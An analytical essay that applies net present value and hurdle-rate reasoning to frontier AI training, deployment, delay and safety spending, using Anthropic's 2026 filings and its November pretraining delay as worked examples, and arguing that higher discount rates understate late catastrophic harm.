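# Net present value and hurdle rates as a guide to AI training and deployment decisions under catastrophic risk

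## The net present value rule and the AI decisions it could govern

Net present value (NPV) measures whether an investment is worth more than it costs. It is the sum of a project's expected cash flows, each discounted to today, minus what the project costs now. A company that follows the NPV rule accepts a project when its NPV is above zero. In a 2001 survey cited in the textbook chapter *Net Present Value and Other Investment Criteria*, 75% of chief financial officers always or almost always calculated NPV when evaluating investments.

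The NPV rule seems well suited to frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, because they spend very large sums long before they earn anything back. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing capacity and infrastructure (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Frontier models also carry some chance of catastrophe, meaning harm too large for the company responsible to pay for. Whether such a company can still use NPV to decide when to train, deploy, delay or spend more on safety depends on how the rule works and what it assumes.

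### Discounting

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because its owner can invest it in the meantime. At 15% a year, $100 grows to $115 after one year and $132.25 after two. Discounting is the same calculation backwards: someone who can earn 15% elsewhere should value $115 due in a year at $100 now. Once every payment is in today's dollars, a company can add them up:

NPV = −I + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

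Here I is the cost now, C₁ is the expected cash flow at the end of year 1 (receipts less running costs), n is the last year of the project and r is the discount rate.

In *A First Encounter with Capital-Budgeting Rules*, the finance economist Ivo Welch explains why the rule works in a simple world where anyone can borrow or lend at 8%. If an owner borrows $1 for a project that pays $1.09 next year, a cent is left after repaying the loan. If the project pays only $1.07, the owner would have done better to lend the dollar out. The owner's impatience doesn't matter, since someone who wants the money early can sell the project or borrow against it. A company's project is compared with what its shareholders could earn by taking the cash and investing it themselves.

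In an invented example, a training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, costs $10 billion now and returns $8 billion at the end of each of the next two years. It also carries a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm in year 10, which the calculations below leave out.

| Discount rate | Year 1 receipt, in today's money | Year 2 receipt, in today's money | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
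| 0% | $8.00 billion | $8.00 billion | +$6.0 billion |
| 15% | $6.96 billion | $6.05 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| 30% | $6.15 billion | $4.73 billion | +$0.9 billion |
| 40% | $5.71 billion | $4.08 billion | −$0.2 billion |

Only the required return changes from row to row, and the project stops being worth doing somewhere between 30% and 40%. The internal rate of return (IRR) is the rate at which NPV is zero. If x is 1/(1 + r), the equation is 8x + 8x² = 10, which gives x ≈ 0.725 and an IRR of about 38%. Finding the IRR of a longer project takes trial and error or a spreadsheet.

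A company can therefore decide by comparing the IRR with the return it requires. This leads to the same decision as NPV when a project has a single upfront payment followed only by receipts, but it can fail when a large cost comes last. Welch describes a project that costs $100,000, pays $205,000 and then requires $102,000 of environmental clean-up. It has two IRRs, −15% and 20%, and a spreadsheet may report one of them without warning. Another project, which costs $10,000, pays $27,000 and ends with a $20,000 clean-up, has no IRR. A training run that causes harm in year 10 follows the same pattern, so NPV is the safer of the two measures to use.

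### Where the rate comes from

The usual discount rate is the cost of capital, the return that investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. Companies often miss that the relevant risk is the project's own. Welch, in *Capital Budgeting Applications and Pitfalls*, imagines a cautious firm with a 5% cost of capital that considers a riskier venture costing $10 million and paying $11 million a year later. At 5%, the venture appears to have a net present value of about $0.48 million. At 15%, the rate that suits its risk, its net present value is about -$0.43 million. A company with a steady advertising business would make the same mistake if it used that business's rate to discount a training run.

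To estimate what return shareholders require, analysts commonly use the capital asset pricing model (CAPM). It assumes that people who own many shares want extra return only for risk that moves with the whole market, because misfortunes that hit one company alone average out across a portfolio. A share's beta measures that market risk. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise or fall one and a half times as much as the market. The required return is the risk-free rate plus beta times the equity risk premium, which is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds. The valuation specialist Aswath Damodaran (2026), in *Data Update 5 for 2026*, puts the dollar risk-free rate at around 4%, and the advisory firm Kroll (2026) recommends a US premium of 5.0%. NYU Stern's *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026) lists a beta of 1.28 for system and application software, so shareholders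 in that industry would require 4% + 1.28 × 5%, or 10.4%. The same table lists a required return of 9.64%, which implies a premium nearer 4.5%, so the estimate depends partly on the analyst's judgment.

Debt is cheaper than equity, and a company's cost of capital is the average of the two, weighted by how much of each it uses. NYU Stern's figures put it at 9.34% for application software, 10.66% for internet software and 6.96% for the US market as a whole. For a small AI firm that has just gone public, Damodaran would start at 11.66%. The rate also depends on who backs the payments. Epoch AI describes a special-purpose company that borrows from investors, buys AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom backed most of that debt, so the company could borrow that part at a lower interest rate.

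A hurdle rate is the minimum annual return a company requires before it approves a project. Damodaran uses the term to mean the cost of capital. Welch distinguishes the two because managers choose the hurdle rate and usually set it 4 to 5 percentage points above the cost of capital, largely to offset optimistic forecasts. Adding that margin to the cost of capital for internet software gives a hurdle rate of about 15%, and Welch reports that venture capitalists use rates as high as 30%. The hypothetical training run has a positive net present value at either rate.

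### Accepting one project and ranking several

Accepting every project with a positive NPV works as long as taking one project doesn't interfere with another, but often it does. Penn State's *Using Rate of Return, Net Value and Ratios for Mutually Exclusive Projects* distinguishes cases in which an investor can take several projects from those in which choosing one rules out the rest.

Suppose the company could instead improve an existing model for $1 billion and receive $2 billion a year later (again illustrative). The upgrade has an IRR of 100%, against 38% for the training run, but IRR doesn't reflect the amount invested. At a 15% discount rate, the upgrade's NPV is only $0.7 billion, against $3.0 billion for the run. If the company can do only one, the run leaves its shareholders about $2.3 billion better off than the upgrade would. The run costs $9 billion more and brings in $6 billion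 more in year 1 and $8 billion more in year 2, a return of 33% on the extra investment. So the run is the better choice at any required return below 33%. Above that, the upgrade also has the higher NPV.

The ranking changes again when money is scarce. *The Profitability Index* (Schill, 2020) considers a manager whose budget can't cover every worthwhile project. The profitability index divides the present value of a project's future cash flows by its initial cost, which gives 1.74 for the upgrade and 1.30 for the training run. If a company with $10 billion could find ten such upgrades, they would add $7.4 billion of NPV, more than twice what the single training run would add. The index works well here because a single budget is the only limit and the company can spend exactly that amount.

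The index can mislead when there is more than one limit. McGraw Hill's *Capital Rationing Models* describes a firm that can invest $10 million in each of two successive periods and must choose among four projects. The two projects with the highest index have a combined NPV of $28 million, but another pair is worth $34 million because one project's early receipts pay for the other. Finding the best set requires searching over combinations, usually with linear programming. The scarce resource need not be money. In one of McGraw Hill's variations, every project needs time from a design department of 12 people.

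An AI company's stock of chips limits how many projects it can take on. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research (work that makes stronger models), safety research and customers, with reference shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". The company says demand for this pool has historically exceeded capacity. A training run with a positive NPV may still be a poor use of chips if another use would earn more.

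### The four decisions

A training run requires large payments for chips, electricity and staff, followed, if the model is good, by revenue less the cost of serving customers. The company can't get back computing time it has used. Much of the money is committed even earlier, because leases bind the company before any particular run begins. Kahn, in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), contrasts those commitments with customers who can leave at any time. If the company owes the lease payments whether or not it trains, the cost of this particular run is what the same chips would otherwise have earned, not the lease payments. The $10 billion in the example is best read as those forgone earnings.

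Deployment, which means putting a trained model into use by customers or inside the company, has different cash flows because the training cost no longer counts. In the example, deployment alone is worth $13.0 billion at 15%. If receipts turn out to be half as large, at $4 billion a year, the training run has an NPV of −$3.5 billion, but deploying the finished model is still worth $6.5 billion. A company that follows the rule will therefore release models it would have refused to train had it known what they would earn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of businesses that adopt AI, treats immediate deployment as irreversible because the implementation cost is sunk. For a developer, some effects of deployment are also irreversible. It can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) it has published, or reverse harm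 that users have already done with it.

A delay postpones training or deployment, while a pause stops it completely. Revenue arrives later, and some of it may go to rivals, while lease payments continue, but the company gains time to learn and prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in November that the company had put off the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, which is how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The company can still train the model later, but it can't recover the lost weeks, and Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Training in November and training in January are mutually exclusive projects, so a positive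 NPV for November isn't enough to justify training then. The company has to compare the NPVs of the two dates.

Safety work (research, testing, security and safeguards meant to lower the chance or size of harm from a model) usually brings in little revenue of its own. The company spends money and chips now to make a loss less likely or less severe. In Gan's model the chips have to come from customers or from capability research, so the company gives up some service or progress. The spending is irreversible, but the knowledge lasts. Safety research lowers the danger at every later date, so work done early protects more of what follows. Tests on one particular model are less durable, and they fit what McGraw Hill treats as a contingent project, worth doing only if the company goes ahead with another project.

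### What the rule assumes

To use NPV for any of these decisions, a company must be able to estimate the cash flows. The formula uses expected values, which are averages over all outcomes weighted by their probability and can be far from the most likely outcome. Welch gives the example of a business with a 46% chance of making $1.2 million, a 44% chance of making $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $10 million in a lawsuit. The business has an expected loss of $8,000, even though its most likely result is a $1.2 million gain.

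The company also needs a discount rate that suits the project's risk and length. Welch finds that using 8.8% when 8% is correct lowers the present value by about 1% over one year. Over 30 years, the same error lowers it by about 20%.

The sum counts only losses that the decision-maker bears. NPV in its usual form measures value to shareholders, so the cash flows exclude external harm, meaning losses that fall on people outside the company and are not charged to it. A company's legal duties can be wider. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the firm is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects, though such a duty does not put a dollar figure on those people's losses.

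The net present value rule applies only to now-or-never choices, because a company that can wait and learn should generally require more than a positive NPV before it commits to something irreversible.

The rule also requires projects to be small enough that none can change the others' cash flows. The NPV of doing two independent projects is then the sum of their separate NPVs, so a company can judge a training run without re-examining everything else it owns. A loss that bankrupted the company would violate this condition by ending all its other projects. A loss that damaged the whole economy would also change the market returns from which the discount rate comes.

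## What a training run earns and what a delay costs

The $8 billion a year in the running example is a forecast that a company has to build from several parts. Researchers begin with experiments, many of which fail, to learn which designs and data are worth a large training run. The run starts with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then improves the model's skill at particular tasks and shapes its behaviour. Once the model is on sale, every customer request also uses computing power. Receipts fall when a better model comes out.

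If a better model ended the example's receipts after one year instead of two, the NPV at 15% would fall from +$3.0 billion to −$3.0 billion. The run breaks even if the model earns for about 18 months.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's costs from leaks and partial disclosures until October 2026, when the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale. The filing covered the first half of the year, when computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A November amendment added the third quarter, which Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) describes in detail. The first-quarter figures below are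 the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Billions of dollars | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, excluding that charge and stock-based pay. The investment research firm Sacra puts operating cash flow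 for the first nine months at $6.6 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which has no bearing on whether a training run pays.

None of these figures isolates a single model, or even the cost of serving customers. Third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times the spending on computing and infrastructure. Sacra warns against treating that ratio as a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers), because the spending also covers research and training. The ratio does imply a margin after computing costs of at least 42%, since computing would have taken 58% of revenue if every chip had served customers. If customers had used only 45% of the computing power, the reference share in Gan's model, that margin would have been 74%. A forecaster who knows only the published totals could defend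 almost any figure between 42% and 74%.

The totals do help to check earlier estimates. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%, which implies that serving customers cost $6.5 billion. Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure bill that quarter was about $5.6 billion. The estimated margin therefore looks too low, unless serving customers involved almost $1 billion of other costs.

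These costs are also growing fast. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. The $10 billion run in the example would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on computing in that quarter.

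Future commitments are much larger still. The October prospectus left their total blank, and readers who added them up got different sums. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion in its headline, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion. The total in the November amendment is $895.4 billion, which includes contracts signed after September and is nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic expects its own long-term capacity to replace expensive short-term capacity, so the cost of serving customers could fall even as the fixed payments rise.

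### Profitable models in an unprofitable company

Defenders of AI companies that lose money often argue that each model earns back its cost and that the losses come from building the next, larger one. To see how this can work in the running example, suppose also that the company starts a new run every year, and that each run costs and returns twice as much as the one before until growth stops in year 4.

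| Year | Cost of that year's run | Receipts from earlier models | Company's cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $0 | −$10 billion |
| 1 | $20 billion | $8 billion | −$12 billion |
| 2 | $40 billion | $24 billion | −$16 billion |
| 3 | $80 billion | $48 billion | −$32 billion |
| 4 | $80 billion | $96 billion | +$16 billion |

Every run in the table has an internal rate of return of 38%, yet the company's losses grow each year until it stops expanding. A company that keeps starting runs like these has negative cash flow if its spending on them grows by more than 38% a year, and positive cash flow if it grows more slowly. At the fourfold growth that You reports, a loss would be weak evidence about whether the individual models were good investments.

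The argument's weakness is that it relies on models that have already earned their money back, while the newest model is always the most expensive. Suppose the $80 billion run of year 3 brings in only half of what the company expected. Discounted at 15%, the run loses $28.0 billion. This is more than the $26.3 billion that the three earlier runs together gained, valued at the same date.

Evidence from 2025 only partly supports the argument. The *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation of leaked and reported figures, puts Anthropic's gross margin at 40%, its training costs at $4.1 billion and its loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation at $5.2 billion. Anthropic therefore earned more from customers than it spent on serving them, but without any training costs it would still have lost $1.1 billion because of spending on staff and other research.

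The profit on a model is hard to define when several models share research. Accountants can choose how to divide the research cost, but no fact about the model determines which division is right. Suppose the company in the example had also spent $12 billion on experiments used in this run and two more like it. The first run's NPV is +$3.0 billion if the company charges none of that cost to it, −$1.0 billion if it charges a third, and −$9.0 billion if it charges all of it.

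The company doesn't need to settle that question to make an investment decision. When deciding whether to start the run, it should ignore money already spent on experiments. When deciding whether to fund the research, it should count the full $12 billion against the value of everything the research makes possible. Three runs worth $3.0 billion each, all started at once, are worth $9.0 billion together, so the research programme loses $3 billion. A company that applied the NPV test only to training runs would miss this loss, because every run passes.

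Revenue is also hard to assign to a single model. Customers who subscribe to a company's service may use several of its models, and some of a new model's value comes from helping researchers build the next one. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, using AI to improve AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That help brings in no immediate revenue, and it may shorten every model's earning period because better models arrive sooner.

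### The months after release

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that AI companies recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote. Ball was responding to the US government, which that month had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

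Anthropic's results fit parts of this account. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. If that is right, customers respond within months when a company's models fall behind.

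But $600 million is only about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's revenue also more than doubled in the quarter that included the government's ban, though it might have grown faster otherwise. Rijo gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now paid roughly nine times as much. Many customers evidently stay with the company when one model replaces another, but they may not if the replacement comes late, since, as Kahn points out, they can leave at any time.

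### Two costs of a six-week delay

How much a delay costs depends mainly on whether the earning period moves with the release date. Suppose that it does, so that every payment and receipt in the example happens six weeks later than planned. If d is the delay in years, here 6/52 or about 0.115, each term in the NPV formula shrinks by the same factor, and so does the total:

Loss = NPV × [1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵈ] = $3.0 billion × [1 − 1/1.15^0.115] ≈ $0.05 billion

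The company gives up 1.6% of the run's NPV, or about $8 million for each week of delay. The delay postpones the run's costs as well as its revenue.

Now suppose that a rival will release a better model on a fixed date, and that this will end the receipts. A six-week delay then removes six weeks of earnings altogether:

Lost revenue = d × annual receipts = 0.115 × $8 billion ≈ $0.9 billion

To find the delay's effect on NPV, the company can subtract the lost amount from the first year's receipts, which fall from $8 billion to about $7.08 billion. That loss is worth $0.80 billion in today's money. Paying the $10 billion training cost six weeks later saves $0.16 billion, so the delay lowers the NPV by about $0.64 billion, a fifth of the run's value.

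The saving disappears if the company has already paid for training, as it has when it delays a finished model's release.

| Effect of a six-week delay on the example | Fall in NPV at 15% |
|---|---|
| Training cost and receipts all come six weeks later | $0.05 billion |
| Receipts come six weeks later; training cost already paid | $0.21 billion |
| A rival ends the receipts on the original date; training cost comes six weeks later | $0.64 billion |
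| A rival ends the receipts on the original date; training cost already paid | $0.80 billion |

Delaying a release therefore costs more than delaying training for the same length of time. Anthropic has also delayed a release for longer than it has delayed training. It held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Amodei's account in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In the example, a four-month delay after training would cost about $0.6 billion if the earning period moved with it. If a rival's release date were fixed, the delay would remove $2.7 billion of revenue before discounting.

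Ball's argument implies that even these figures could be too low, because they spread the receipts evenly over the year. If half of the first year's $8 billion arrived in the first 13 weeks, while the model was still ahead of its competitors, losing six of those weeks would cost about $1.8 billion, twice the estimate above.

Other considerations lower the estimate. The company can keep selling its existing model during the delay, so the $8 billion should include only what the new model adds. The earning period may also end because the company releases its own next model. If the delay pushes that release back too, the smaller loss of $0.05 billion is more accurate, but the delay then affects later runs as well. If the company planned to start a run worth $3.0 billion every year indefinitely, moving the whole series back by six weeks would cost about $0.37 billion.

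### Computing power that the company has already bought

The calculations so far assume that the company has another use for its chips during the delay. If the chips stand idle, it also loses what they could have earned. Suppose the example's $10 billion covers 26 weeks of chip use. Six idle weeks would then waste about $2.3 billion. Together with the $0.64 billion lost when the rival's date is fixed, this would cancel nearly all of the run's $3.0 billion NPV.

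Anthropic spent about $0.76 billion a week on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or $4.6 billion over six weeks. Only a complete shutdown would waste that much, because a company that postpones pretraining can use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or continue post-training. Anthropic was also buying expensive short-term capacity because it didn't have enough of its own. Chips freed by a delay could replace some of those purchases, so the delay might save money on computing.

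Anthropic owes most of the payments whether or not it delays, so they aren't a cost of the delay. But they make a long delay dangerous for a company whose revenue depends on having a competitive model, because the bills continue while customers leave. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in late September, so a six-week delay would not have put it in that danger.

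### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January as a precaution. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted its next generation of models to meet a higher standard than it had reached. Amodei adds that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

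According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and running models for users. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. For a company short of skilled researchers, these transfers may cost more than the six-week delay because they don't end in January.

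Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the same announcement paused the general release of new frontier models. The company has already paid to train any model the pause holds back, so the costlier rows of the table apply. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Still, the decision departed from the prospectus a month earlier, which Mowshowitz had read as ruling out a slowdown unless the whole industry joined.

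The delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities only briefly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research and development continue during the delay, and the January run can use whatever researchers learn before it starts.

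Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks if the company keeps to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. The model behind these estimates has very wide uncertainty, so they are more useful for comparing the two measures than for predicting dates.

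If research during the delay makes up most of the lost time, the commercial loss should be small as well, since the January model will be better than the November one would have been. That research is also much of the reason the delay postpones danger so little, so most of the delay's benefit has to come from the security and alignment work that the company completes before training begins. Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure that benefit.

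Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on post-training anyway. In that case the delay would cost almost nothing. Another commenter replied that a false public statement would risk exposure by whistleblowers. Neither offered evidence about Anthropic's training schedule, and without it nobody outside the company can say how far the start date moved.

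### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on November 30, the day of the announcement, and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. If investors had thought the delay was very expensive, one might expect the price to fall, so the rise is some evidence that they didn't consider it a disaster. But other news was moving the price at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost nothing or that it made the company more valuable.

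Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise in Anthropic's stock to this news. Gains at two internet security companies support that explanation, since Anthropic's training schedule is unlikely to have caused them. In a Korean market report, 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, lists gains of 11.9% for Cloudflare and 10.1% for its competitor Palo Alto Networks.

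The shares were also recovering from a fall. Anthropic had sold them at $83 on November 19, and within days they had dropped into the $70s. They rose 10.98% on the Friday before the announcement, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). 정 suggests that some of Monday's buyers thought the price had fallen too far, and that the safety measures had also increased confidence in the company.

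Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement by first removing the part of a share's movement that the market explains. The Nasdaq index rose by 1.45% that day. With the software industry's beta of 1.28, that would account for a rise of about 1.9% and leave 14% unexplained. But this estimate has to rely on the industry's beta, because estimating Anthropic's own would take months of prices and there were less than two weeks of them. The method also can't divide the remaining 14% between the delay and the encryption news. Minute-by-minute prices might help if the two reports came out far enough apart, although rumours had circulated before trading began.

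Investors may also have reacted to what the delay implied about the company. A business that chooses a six-week delay may be confident in its lead, or may have a next model powerful enough to need better security. Either would be good news for shareholders and could raise the share price even though the delay itself cost money.

Even without other news, the share price would be a poor measure of a loss this small. Anthropic's market value rose by $190 billion that day to $1.42 trillion. The $0.9 billion of lost revenue in the example is less than 0.1% of the company's value the Friday before, far too little to detect in a share price that was moving by more than 10% a day.

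## Why a higher hurdle rate does not account for safety risk

A company might demand a higher return before approving a training run it thinks is dangerous. This makes it more cautious about most business risks, but not about losses that come years after the revenue, because a higher discount rate reduces the present value of later losses more than that of earlier revenue. In the running example, the expected harm is 1% of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion, in year 10. The calculations below charge all of it to the company, although in practice the company might pay only part.

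### What a risk premium pays for

A risk premium compensates shareholders for market risk, not for the chance that one project fails. *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (Love, 2017) quotes finance professor Ravi Jagannathan's example of Boeing and McDonnell Douglas bidding for the same defence contract. Each bid may well fail, but an investor who owns shares in both companies doesn't care which one wins, so they need no extra return for that risk.

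The chance of failure belongs in the cash flows. If there is a 20% chance that the run produces a model nobody buys, expected receipts fall from $8 billion to $6.4 billion a year, and the NPV at 15%, leaving out the harm, falls from $3.0 billion to $0.4 billion. The company could get the same NPV by keeping receipts at $8 billion and raising the discount rate to about 34%. For a longer project, the two methods would give different results. A 20% chance of failure reduces the present value of a receipt in year 10 by 20%, while raising the rate from 15% to about 34% reduces it by 79%. The higher rate would also reduce the present value of a loss in year 10 by 79%, which makes a dangerous project look better.

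Companies often raise the hurdle rate anyway to offset optimistic forecasts. Ruback (2011), in *Downsides and DCF*, says the forecasts are optimistic because managers leave out unlikely bad outcomes, and notes that academics generally prefer to correct the forecasts themselves.

### How high companies set their hurdle rates

In the autumn of 1990, Poterba and Summers surveyed chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies for *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995). The average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation, well above the average return shareholders had earned over the previous half-century. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan write in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* (2011) that people expected inflation of about 5% at the time, so the average was nearly 18% before adjusting for inflation. These hurdle rates were also unrelated to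 the companies' betas, they note, so the executives weren't adding a premium for market risk.

*Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues, 2016) reports on a survey sent to thousands of chief financial officers and matches the 127 replies to public financial data. The average hurdle rate was about 15%, against a cost of capital of about 8%. The sample is small, and companies that answer surveys may be unusual. But the respondents seem to have answered carefully, since Mante (2017), in a digest of the paper, reports that the sales figures in 97% of the replies matched public records.

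Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, used companies' calls with investors instead of surveys. With a team of assistants, they read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021. Hurdle rates averaged 15.7% across 1,284 companies, while companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4% across 1,303. The software company Intuit, for example, said in 2014 that its cost of capital was 9% or 9.5% and its hurdle rate was 15%.

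Part of that gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and use a higher hurdle rate to make up for them. Among companies that included all such costs in the cash flows, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, about 3 percentage points above the average cost of capital. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) reports the same gap.

Economists disagree about why the rest of the gap exists:

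- Jagannathan and colleagues attribute it mainly to a shortage of managers and staff. Companies with plenty of cash but limited management turn down profitable projects to keep room for better ones. Companies also add something for risks specific to a project, although shareholders could diversify those away. Love suggests that managers may be protecting their own careers.
- Many managers told investors that a stable hurdle rate keeps spending disciplined. Gormsen and Huber find that companies with market power can best afford to keep it high when the cost of capital falls.
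- Wood (2026), in *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered*, argues that growing companies can raise only so much money and use the hurdle rate to ration it.
- Barry, Carlin and colleagues, in *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, report that nearly 80% of financial officers use an elevated rate, and argue that it can help in negotiations. A manager who can't approve a project below 15% has a reason to insist on lower prices from suppliers.

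The finding that cash-rich companies add the most fits poorly with Wood's theory, though that theory concerns long-run limits that companies plan for, not a present shortage of cash. Wood also points out that Gormsen and Huber's own explanations account for less than a tenth of how much the gap varies between companies.

For a training run, the disagreement matters less than the fact that none of the explanations concerns a loss that arrives after a project has stopped earning. There is no particular reason to think a rate that suits a shortage of managers or a negotiation with a chip supplier is also right for a catastrophe in year 10.

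Companies may still use a higher hurdle rate to account for safety risk. *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances* (Summers, 1986) surveyed 200 major corporations about the tax deductions they receive as equipment ages. These deductions are nearly certain, so in theory a company should discount them at the after-tax riskless rate, but the companies typically used about 15%.

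### What a higher rate does to a late loss

The table applies one rate to every cash flow in the running example, including the expected harm.

| Discount rate | NPV without the harm | Expected harm in today's money | NPV with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$4.9 billion | $6.1 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| 8.4% | +$4.2 billion | $4.5 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| 15% | +$3.0 billion | $2.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
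| 20% | +$2.2 billion | $1.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 30% | +$0.9 billion | $0.7 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| 40% | −$0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | −$0.5 billion |

(Each figure is rounded separately.)

A company that used Gormsen and Huber's average cost of capital, 8.4%, would reject the run. At their average hurdle rate, 15.7%, the NPV is about +$0.6 billion and the company would accept it, even though the margin above the cost of capital was supposed to make the company more selective.

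Raising the rate from 15% to 30% cuts the present value of the year 1 receipt by 12% and that of the year 10 loss by 71%. Until the rate reaches about 19%, the loss shrinks by more dollars than the receipts do, so the NPV rises. Above that, the receipts shrink by more and the NPV falls. The company rejects the run once the rate exceeds about 32%, but mainly because the discounted receipts barely cover the training cost. At that rate, the $10 billion of expected harm has a present value of $0.6 billion.

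If the harm were a bill for exactly $10 billion due in ten years, discounting it at 15% would put its cost today at $2.5 billion. That would be enough only if the company could set the money aside and earn 15% a year on it for a decade. To be sure of paying, the company would have to buy something like safe government bonds, and at the riskless rate of about 4% it would need $6.8 billion today.

*Conceptual Problems in the Use of Risk-Adjusted Discount Rate* (Kastro and Kulakov, 2021) retells a much older example of the same problem by the finance scholar William Beedles. A project costs $5,000, pays $11,500 after a year and then requires an uncertain final payment that averages $6,600. In one version the payment is either $6,200 or $7,000. In a riskier version it is either $5,200 or $8,000. If the company uses 9% for the safer version and 11% for the riskier one, the NPV rises from −$4.63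 to +$3.65. The difference is small but in the wrong direction, so the company rejects the safer version and accepts the riskier one.

### Two internal rates of return

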